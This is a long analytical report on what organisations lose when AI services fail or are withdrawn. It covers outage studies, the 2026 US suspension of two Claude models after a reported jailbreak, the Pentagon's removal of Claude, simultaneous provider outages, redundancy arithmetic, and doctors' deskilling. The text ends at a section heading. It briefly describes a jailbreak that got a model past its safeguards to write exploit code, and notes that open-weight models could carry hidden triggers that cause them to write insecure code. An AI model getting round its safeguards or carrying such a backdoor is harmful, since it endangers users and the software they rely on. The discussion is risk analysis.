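The most useful recent evidence on programmers is *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related computing services between January 2025 and October 2026. The 17 providers that train and sell their own models had 709 disruptions that affected programmers' tools and lasted between an hour and a day. At least one of these providers was having such a disruption in about 14% of hours.

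Wu matched the registry with records from Ethereum, a public ledger for digital currencies. Some traders on Ethereum write programs, or bots, that profit from price differences between exchanges. The ledger shows when a trader releases a new bot and every trade the bot makes, so Wu could separate the development of bots from their trading.

An eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic had the following estimated effect on the number of traders releasing a new bot:

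| Day | Traders releasing a bot, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% |
| One day later | 82% |
| Two days later | 66% |
| Three days later | 123% |

Wu explains the second dip by the time a bot takes to build. An outage delays that day's release if it interrupts final testing, and a release two days away if it interrupts the writing. The work then partly catches up on the last day. The shortfall over the first three days adds up to 85% of one normal day's releases, and the last day makes up 23% of a normal day's releases, about a quarter of the shortfall. Even that rebound could be due to chance. The remaining releases may have arrived later or not at all.

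Bots that were already running traded at their normal rate. They have to act within milliseconds, so they cannot wait several seconds for a language model to reply. Similarly, when other firms use AI to write their software, an outage delays the next version while the current one keeps working. But a service stops at once if the AI itself answers customers.

Wu also checked whether the drop was larger in 2026 than in 2025, as it should be if programmers are becoming more dependent on AI. The drop was similar in both years, but the margin of error is so wide that the effect could have grown or shrunk by half. On Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum, traders published about a quarter fewer programs during OpenAI outages, but one measure of new bots showed no change when Wu counted outages at all providers.

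Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which found that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. They had apparently learned from the assistant how to answer customers better. So using AI can leave people more capable even when it is unavailable, at least in jobs where they still talk to customers themselves.

The other five outage studies that Wu cites are all about financial markets. Researchers study trading and public code because both leave precise public records. A hospital's records of delayed discharge summaries are private, so this research largely leaves out the places where an outage might do the most harm.

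### From hours to months

A short outage can lead to estimates that are too low or too high for the damage from a long one. Suppose an office completes 100 tasks a day. A one-day AI outage stops 30 of them, but staff finish 25 of those later in the week, so only 5 are lost for good. If the AI stayed off for three months, the office would lose 30 tasks a day at first, because staff could not keep postponing work until the AI came back. They would then find other tools or relearn old methods, and the daily loss might fall to 15. Projecting a loss of 5 tasks a day over the three months would therefore greatly underestimate the damage, while projecting 30 would overestimate it.

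The Italian ban lasted long enough for some adaptation, but much of it consisted of regaining access to ChatGPT, which would be impossible if the provider switched the model off everywhere. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output was down 7.4% in the fourth week of the ban, after almost no loss in the third. This does not suggest steady improvement, although weekly estimates are noisy. Records of code or trades don't show how people adapt. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) uses diaries kept by office workers to study this.

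A worldwide shutdown would also leave researchers without a comparison group. They could measure the effects of the Italian ban because French programmers still had ChatGPT. But this method, difference-in-differences, measures only how the gap between the two countries changed, so it misses any harm that spreads to both.

None of these studies measures the loss from an outage when organisations no longer have another way to do the work. By April 2023, hardly any firm could have dismissed the staff who knew the old methods, because ChatGPT had not existed six months earlier. To measure that loss, researchers would need to know which organisations had kept a working fallback before an outage began, and neither GitHub nor stock exchanges record this.

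## Models withdrawn by government order in 2026

In 2026 two US government orders took Claude models away from people already using them. The order of 12 June gave Anthropic a few hours to cut off its two newest models. The public lost Claude Fable 5 for just under 19 days, while selected American organisations regained access to the other model, Claude Mythos 5, after two weeks. An earlier order, announced on 27 February, gave the Defense Department six months to remove all Anthropic products, and the department took about eight.

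### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Perez describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) passed anything touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and repair software flaws.

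On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. When Anthropic didn't comply, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive.

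The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded when it took effect using a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and published the log in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's statement. The model replied at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 he got an error message telling him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

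The directive barred only foreign nationals, but under US export law this includes foreigners living in the United States. The law firm Steptoe explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving one of them access counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have needed licences to serve a German in Berlin, an Indian in Texas and some of its own engineers. A provider can usually estimate which country a user is in, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

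### The argument over the jailbreak

The government has not published the directive or its evidence, so its case has to be pieced together from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also reports officials' claim that export controls were a last resort. An official told Axios that the government had not acted against other models because none on the market was as capable as Mythos. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic says the White House never raised the suspicion.

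Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic saw had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process.

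On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. However, she got the report from Anthropic and later campaigned against the controls. The tests also do not resolve the government's other complaint. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Officials who heard of a flaw in those safeguards had some reason to want the model off while they found out how serious it was.

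### A staged return

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and institutions according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to reimpose licensing, according to The State of AI, a news site. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

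Fable 5 came back slightly less useful. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests and sends them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had written in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to warn it promptly of significant jailbreaks.

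### What users lost

Most organisations lost little. The consultancy Gartner attributed this to Fable 5 having been live for only three days. *Total Recall*, by the consultancy Forrester, adds that many firms were testing the model but most had not yet built it into their products. Organisations could also fall back on Anthropic's other models, which all kept working. Some software switched its users to these automatically. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, a notice from the software company Cosmic to its customers, warned that any workflow rerouted to Opus 4.8 during the suspension would stay there until someone switched it back.

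*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment, much as earlier researchers treated Italy's ChatGPT ban. It tracks pull requests, or proposed code changes, from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It compares users who lost and regained Fable 5 with users who had Opus 4.8 throughout. The paper reports that Fable 5 did not get more work done, although it scores 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

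This design improves on the Italian studies because any effect should appear when users lose the model and reverse when they get it back. An unrelated event could produce the same pattern only if it affected Fable 5 users alone, began on 12 June and ended on 1 July. But the result applies to people who had used Fable 5 for three days, barely long enough to learn what it could do that Opus 4.8 could not, and who still had a strong model from the same company.

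The loudest complaints came from people who repair software. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, urging the government to lift the restrictions. They were mainly worried about the future, fearing that AI companies would remove abilities that defenders need while Chinese developers and hackers kept theirs. Anthropic argued in its defence that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, defenders could do the same work with Opus 4.8, which suggests that the immediate loss from withdrawing Fable 5 was small.

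Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, because Anthropic rates it above every other model at finding and exploiting security flaws. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck in security is verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that such models have already found. So two weeks without Mythos 5 probably delayed the discovery of flaws more than their repair.

There is little evidence of harm to public bodies. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, but Nolan's report includes no example of work that stopped. The clearest case is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which wanted to use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay partly to the export controls and partly to months of negotiation with Anthropic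 over what ENISA could use. By the time ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version, 5.1, which the agency did not receive.

### Responses outside the United States

The political reaction was much larger than the damage. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Politicians in France and Britain called for "sovereign AI", models and computing that their own countries control. The European Commission is taking a more modest step by drawing up a plan with ENISA for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The plan may give Europeans earlier access to American models, but it won't keep those models running if the US government orders them shut down.

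*Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build fully open AI search tools, cites the suspension as a reason for organisations to control every stage of a model's life cycle. It argues that downloading someone else's weights may not give an organisation enough control. Downloaded weights would, however, have kept working on 12 June.

For ordinary customers, the episode exposed weaknesses in two common precautions. A contract can oblige a provider to repair faults quickly, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, points out that the provider cannot fix a withdrawal the law requires. A second supplier helps only if the government does not restrict it too. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the government, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from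 Senator Schiff's office. Customers who had switched to OpenAI could still fall back on GPT-5.5, although it was not a frontier model.

### The Defense Department's phase-out

In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for classified work, and until early 2026 its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Defense Department's classified networks. Department staff used it mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports.

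The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and allowed six months for a switch to another provider.

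The department itself cited dependence as one of its arguments. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had worried the software might fail or refuse a request during an operation. He recalled that leaders were shocked to be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the defence-software company that hosted Claude on military networks, who called installing a different model simple. But staff had built automated workflows around Claude, and a replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, also expected users to keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones.

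Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes the effects three weeks into the phase-out. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sort data. Palantir had used Claude Code to build parts of Maven, its system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and would have to rebuild some of those parts. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

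The deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, as the department issued new memos that restarted the countdown. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that orders also took time to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic products by 1 August. Contractors could find this difficult when Claude was hidden inside another company's product.

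On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. But the department had also relied on a second law, which defines supply-chain risk more broadly, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

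About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Michael was slightly less categorical in a 20 November television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out war and supply-chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses.

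It is unclear how much the phase-out disrupted the department's work. In June, Michael said that the transition was about two-thirds complete and that OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Claude on classified networks with minimal disruption, MeriTalk reported. He had led the department's side of the dispute, so he had reason to play down any problems, while the anonymous staff who complained to Reuters preferred Claude. The department finished in well under the 12 to 18 months that the contractor had feared for some systems. Either it sped up its approvals or it could often put a new model into an already-approved system.

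### What decided the damage

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Under five hours from the written order | Six months, later extended to seven |
| Age of the dependence | Three days | More than a year |
| Nearest substitute | Opus 4.8, available at once | Rival models that first needed security approval |
| Exemptions | None for two weeks, then more than 100 US organisations | Available from the start for critical work with no alternative |
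| Conditions for return | Settled in private talks | None announced |

Notice and the nearness of a substitute have to be considered together. Roughly,

time without a working system = time needed to switch − notice given

with a minimum of zero. Most Fable 5 users could switch in minutes, so a few hours' notice was enough. If the Defense Department had lost Claude as abruptly, its analysts would have been without a comparable model on classified networks until a replacement was approved, which Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, suggested would take more than a month even to begin. Instead, Claude kept running while they prepared. The older a dependence is, the longer switching usually takes, because people have built more around the model.

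A government can give months of notice only if the danger is not immediate. Nobody thought Claude was about to cause a disaster at the Pentagon, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran. A government that believes attackers are already exploiting a model has to rely on exemptions instead, which require knowing who the critical users are. Anthropic had already vetted the organisations that used Mythos 5, which probably made it easier to restore their access first, but it had no comparable list of the hospitals using Fable 5.

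The Defense Department wrote its exemption rule at the start. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, exemptions were limited to mission-critical work with no viable alternative, only the department's chief information officer could grant them, and units had to submit a plan for managing the risk. Such a rule protects essential work but favours units that never arranged a fallback, because they can truthfully claim to have no alternative.

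Uncertainty about whether a model will return also affects how people respond. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would delay removing Claude, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle. Others wondered whether to commit to a rival or stay ready to switch back quickly. Fable 5 users faced the same choice with less information. Sacks had said publicly that the model could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, but not what would count as a fix or how long approval would take. The suspension lasted 19 days, so a firm that needed two weeks to move to a rival would have gained only about five days by starting at once. If the suspension had lasted six months, the same move would have gained more than five months. On 13 June, customers could not know how long it would last.

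## Three AI suppliers down at once: the outages of 3 September 2026

Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June could move to another company's model, but on the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026 three large suppliers had trouble at once. Anthropic's Claude failed first, then Grok, the chatbot from SpaceX's xAI, and then OpenAI's ChatGPT. All three had recovered within four hours of the first failure.

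### The morning in sequence

The times below are Pacific time. They come from the companies' status notices and statements, many of which are collected in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An "infrastructure issue" |
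| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | Just after 10 a.m. | An outage at SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 7:43 a.m. | Main fault fixed at 8:17 a.m., further errors until 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Claude and ChatGPT answered some requests while others failed, which their companies reported as "elevated errors". A copy of Anthropic's notices in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that engineers had identified the cause by 6:41 a.m. but needed another two and a half hours to end the errors. The errors affected seven models, old and new. Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 users in June, was one of the last two to recover, so switching to an older model from the same provider would not have avoided the errors this time.

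ChatGPT's failure drew the most complaints. Downdetector, a site where users report faults, received more than 340,000 reports, the most for ChatGPT in more than a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several providers, blamed its own problems that morning on Grok and Claude.

Organisations that used these services could do little but wait. Duke University told its users about the ChatGPT outage at 8:11 a.m. Pacific time, with no estimate of when service would return, according to the log in Duke IT's *AI* (2026). It told them about the Claude outage at 8:29, two hours after Claude's errors began. The University of Iowa saw no direct effect on its campus and advised people to use other tools for critical tasks. Neither university recorded what work stopped.

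### What connected the failures

SpaceX apologised for the Memphis outage to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its chips. One of them is Anthropic, which had agreed earlier in the year to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Claude and Grok also failed within seven minutes of each other, so a shared fault in Memphis is the most likely explanation for both failures.

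Neither company confirmed it. SpaceX's apology did not mention Anthropic or Colossus 1, and Google rents SpaceX capacity too, according to techyes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* (2026). Anthropic also runs Claude on other companies' equipment. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* notes that Anthropic had openly blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for a different fault on 28 August but did not do so in September. One Claude model, Sonnet 5, had already failed for 19 minutes before Grok's trouble began.

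ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect with the other two. Some users on X guessed that people switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule this out, because a routing error can cause an overload. But it can do so without an influx of users from other services. OpenAI (2026) reported that a routing change on 14 July had sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and disrupted ChatGPT for 40 minutes.

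Downdetector's figures also make the guess less likely. Its US reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. If reports are roughly proportional to users, moving every Claude and Grok user to ChatGPT would have added less than a tenth to its traffic. The true figure could be higher, because coding agents send far more requests than people do and don't submit reports to Downdetector. But software that switches suppliers automatically would have sent its requests to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs reach its models, and the faults OpenAI listed were in ChatGPT and Codex.

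The guess fits Google's Gemini better. Outside monitoring showed more failed requests to Gemini between about 7:45 and 8:15 a.m., almost exactly when ChatGPT had its routing error. Google did not confirm a general outage. It confirmed only a problem with newly created API keys, the codes that a program needs to use the service. People rushing to a backup would have been creating new keys, but no public evidence shows that this caused the problem.

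CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a failure shared by all three companies. Notebookcheck found no incident in Microsoft's records that matched a rumour that its Azure cloud had caused all three outages.

### How much a second supplier helps

Redundancy means having more of something than normal work requires, so that one part can fail without stopping the whole system. It helps less when the parts fail at the same time.

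Suppose a firm has two suppliers and each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. This is close to the real figures. Notebookcheck reports 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. Over a year's 8,760 hours, that comes to about 13 minutes.

A common-cause failure breaks this calculation, because several supposedly independent systems fail through something they share. If p is the fraction of time each supplier is down, and c is the part of that downtime with a shared cause, then

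fraction of time both are down = c·p + [(1 − c)·p]²

When a tenth of the downtime is shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, or 4.4 hours a year. The second term adds about 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

| Suppliers | All down at once, if independent | All down at once, if a tenth of downtime is common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours a year | 44 hours a year |
| 2 | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
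| 3 | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |

A second supplier is still worth having, since it removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. A third with the same weak point saves only another 11 minutes a year, so a firm with two suppliers gains more by finding out which weak points they share than by adding a third.

Claude and Grok were both failing throughout the 34 minutes of ChatGPT's routing error on the morning of 3 September. By the same arithmetic, if the three services failed independently and Grok is about as reliable as the others, they would take about 500 years to accumulate 34 minutes of joint failure. If a fault in Memphis took down both Claude and Grok, only two independent failures had to coincide, and 34 minutes of overlap would accumulate in about two and a half years. Coincidence would then be enough to explain why ChatGPT failed at the same time.

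The shared weak point is hard to find because it often lies several companies away from the customer. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes a case from June 2025, when Google Cloud distributed a faulty settings update worldwide within seconds and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that delivers and protects websites, then lost several products because they relied on storage that had failed along with Google Cloud. A customer who had bought from both companies for safety could have lost services from each at the same time.

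AI companies are exposed in the same way. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage of nearly seven hours on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption. Tauschek advises firms to record the cloud, region, network and login service behind each important use of AI. Financial supervisors can demand these details from some shared suppliers, but most organisations that use AI must rely on what their suppliers choose to disclose.

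### Room for a failed supplier's users

Even suppliers that share nothing can fail together if one goes down and the others cannot absorb its customers. Suppose three suppliers each handle 100 requests a second. If one fails, the other two must handle 150 each, so every supplier needs capacity for 150 and must normally keep a third of it spare. With only two suppliers, each must keep half its capacity spare. To survive the loss of any two out of three, each must keep two-thirds spare.

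Suppliers of unequal size need more spare capacity. If one handles 60% of all requests and two others handle 20% each, losing the largest leaves the other two with 50% each. To be ready for that, they would each have to keep 60% of their capacity idle.

No supplier has much reason to pay for spare chips on its own. The chips would mostly protect its rivals' customers, who pay it nothing until they switch over.

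Services can also run short of things other than chips. OpenAI blamed one ChatGPT outage on a login component with too little spare capacity. Software kept retrying the failed requests, which worsened the overload. A program that retries each failed request three times can turn 100 requests into 400 just when the service can handle fewer than usual. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 19 July, maintenance knocked out one regional copy of a database and the rest of the system in that region could not cope. ilert's *Postmortem Library* draws the lesson from this incident that operators should prove under full load that the remaining components can carry everything.

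Customers can avoid making an overload worse. Tauschek recommends "circuit breakers", which temporarily stop a program from calling a failing service, and queues that hold requests until the service has capacity. Long-running agents also need checkpoints to resume from, because one failed request may interrupt many minutes of work. An agent that restarts from the beginning might send the same payment twice.

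### Switching to another model

Shelby recommends putting a layer of software, often called a gateway, between a firm's systems and its models. When one supplier fails, the gateway translates requests into the form another supplier accepts and sends them there. The firm has to pay to build and run the gateway, and needs a second copy of it to keep it from becoming a new single point of failure.

A gateway can make two models accept the same request but cannot make them answer it equally well, so Tauschek wants firms to test the backup model on their real prompts before an outage. The tests should check whether it returns data in the format that other software expects, uses tools correctly, follows the firm's safety rules and responds quickly enough. They should also check what it costs. The firm must keep its contract and login details for the second supplier active. Tauschek also recommends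 "game days", on which staff disable the main supplier and measure how long the switch takes, how much quality falls, and whether they can switch back cleanly.

Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC, interviewed in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, knows of no way to move logins or the state of an existing conversation to another model. A firm can keep its own copies of prompts and results so that staff can at least restart from those.

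The switch also has to start promptly. OpenAI posted its first notice at 7:58 a.m., 15 minutes after its routing error began, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). A firm that sent its own test requests every minute would have noticed the problem sooner.

An easier option is to reach the same model through another provider. One commenter in shorsher's forum thread, *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API*, recommends using Claude through Amazon or Google, which host the same models and, in the commenter's experience, fail less often. This avoids most of the retesting because the model is the same. It would not have helped in June, when the government's order removed Fable 5 from every cloud platform.

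### Reserving capacity and ranking users

A firm that worries about overload at its second supplier can pay to reserve capacity there. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on AI, and a fifth of its work is essential. Reserving a backup for that fifth might cost $200,000 a year if reserved capacity has the same price as capacity in use. With the failure rates above, the firm would need the backup and be able to use it for about 39 hours a year, so each of those hours would cost about $5,100. That is worth paying if the firm's essential work is worth $50,000 an hour, but not if its staff can finish the work the next day.

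Reserved capacity still depends on the supplier's equipment and contracts. On 2 June, an internal fault at OpenAI slowed requests from both "Priority Processing" customers and those paying the ordinary rate, because both relied on the same component. A supplier may also rent its capacity from a company that can take it back. Musk has described Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 from SpaceX as running for 180 days, with either side able to cancel at 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that SpaceX "might need it back at some point".

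Giving essential users priority requires much less spare equipment than serving everyone. In the earlier example, three equal suppliers each handle 100 requests a second. If 20 of each 100 are essential and two suppliers fail, the third can handle all 60 essential requests with its existing capacity, as long as it turns away most of the others. To handle all 300 requests, it would need to triple its capacity.

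But someone has to decide beforehand which requests are essential. A firm can do this for its own work. Tauschek suggests setting a recovery time for each task and deciding whether it will wait, move to a smaller model or go back to people. A provider cannot easily tell a hospital's discharge summary from a student's essay, and if it asked customers whether their requests were essential, they would all have a reason to say yes. A public register of essential users might solve this, but someone would have to check claims and keep the list current.

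### Models on local machines

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not need anyone else's spare capacity. Notebookcheck considers this a better precaution than a second subscription, because customers can rarely tell whether two subscriptions depend on the same equipment. Some models now fit on a phone, and Meta's free Muse Glimmer runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

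These small models are weaker than the large ones in data centres, partly because of memory. A model needs at least enough memory to hold its weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a single card. One with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes, which requires seven of Nvidia's H100 chips, and answering requests takes more memory still. A firm that wants a backup close to frontier quality therefore has to buy and staff a small computing centre. Even then, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

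The gap matters more for some tasks than others. A small model may sort emails or summarise a meeting well enough but fail at a long programming job. A local machine can also serve only a limited number of people at once, so a backup sized for the clinic will not be enough for the whole hospital. Using the backup every day for routine work keeps it maintained and spreads its cost, but staff need to be able to pause that work in an emergency.

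The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American lawmakers and security officials object to relying on them. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then, for example, write insecure code. Inspecting the weights would not reliably reveal this. Chinese rules on political speech can also shape a model's answers, and firms that build on these models may find it hard to switch later.

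The case for using them is that they are capable, free to download and easy to adapt. A copy running on a machine with no internet connection cannot send users' data to China, a common worry about Chinese AI services. Nobody can switch that copy off remotely either, although a government could make it illegal to use.

I think most private firms can manage the objections to a Chinese model if it is a backup that runs only a few dozen hours a year. They can keep the model offline, have a person check its work, and prevent it from changing other systems. The objections are more serious for a power grid or a defence contractor, where one hidden flaw could do great harm and a ban is more likely. If thousands of organisations chose the same Chinese model, a ban or the discovery of a hidden flaw would be a common-cause failure, because they would all lose their backup at once. An American open-weight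 model would avoid some of these objections, and a critical service could test one now even if it performs less well.

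## Whether people can still do the work: doctors and programmers without AI

If a government bans people from running any capable model, even on their own machines, they will have to do the work themselves. Some of the most direct evidence on whether they still can comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

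Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were in a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

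Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The margin of error on this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. If AI caused the fall, a clinic that used it for a few months and then lost it would do worse than one that had never had it.

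### Why the Polish study cannot prove a loss of skill

All 19 doctors got the AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists time trends, the season and a different mix of patients as possible causes.

The mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The median age of patients examined without AI fell from 62 to 59, and doctors find adenomas less than half as often in people under 60. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but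 they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded. The records of 37% of patients did not give the reason for the examination.

With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet a randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about a fifth. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened.

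Even if the doctors got worse, they may not have lost any skill. Someone with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget the job in three months, especially while doing nearly half of all examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker might disappear within weeks of a shutdown, but the study couldn't test this because the doctors kept using AI for their other examinations.

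Later studies have not confirmed the fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas remained good at it. If skill faded steadily with exposure to AI, the decline should have been clearer after three years than after three months. But this study was observational too, and covered only one centre.

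The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. That trial is probably *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which counted polyps of at least 5 mm because Norway's national registry does. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the Japanese team say the studies differ too much in length, participants and method to support a firm conclusion.

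So the evidence that experienced doctors lose the skill is weak. But the doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI during the studies, so neither result shows what happens to doctors who use AI every day until it is switched off.

### Giving up sooner

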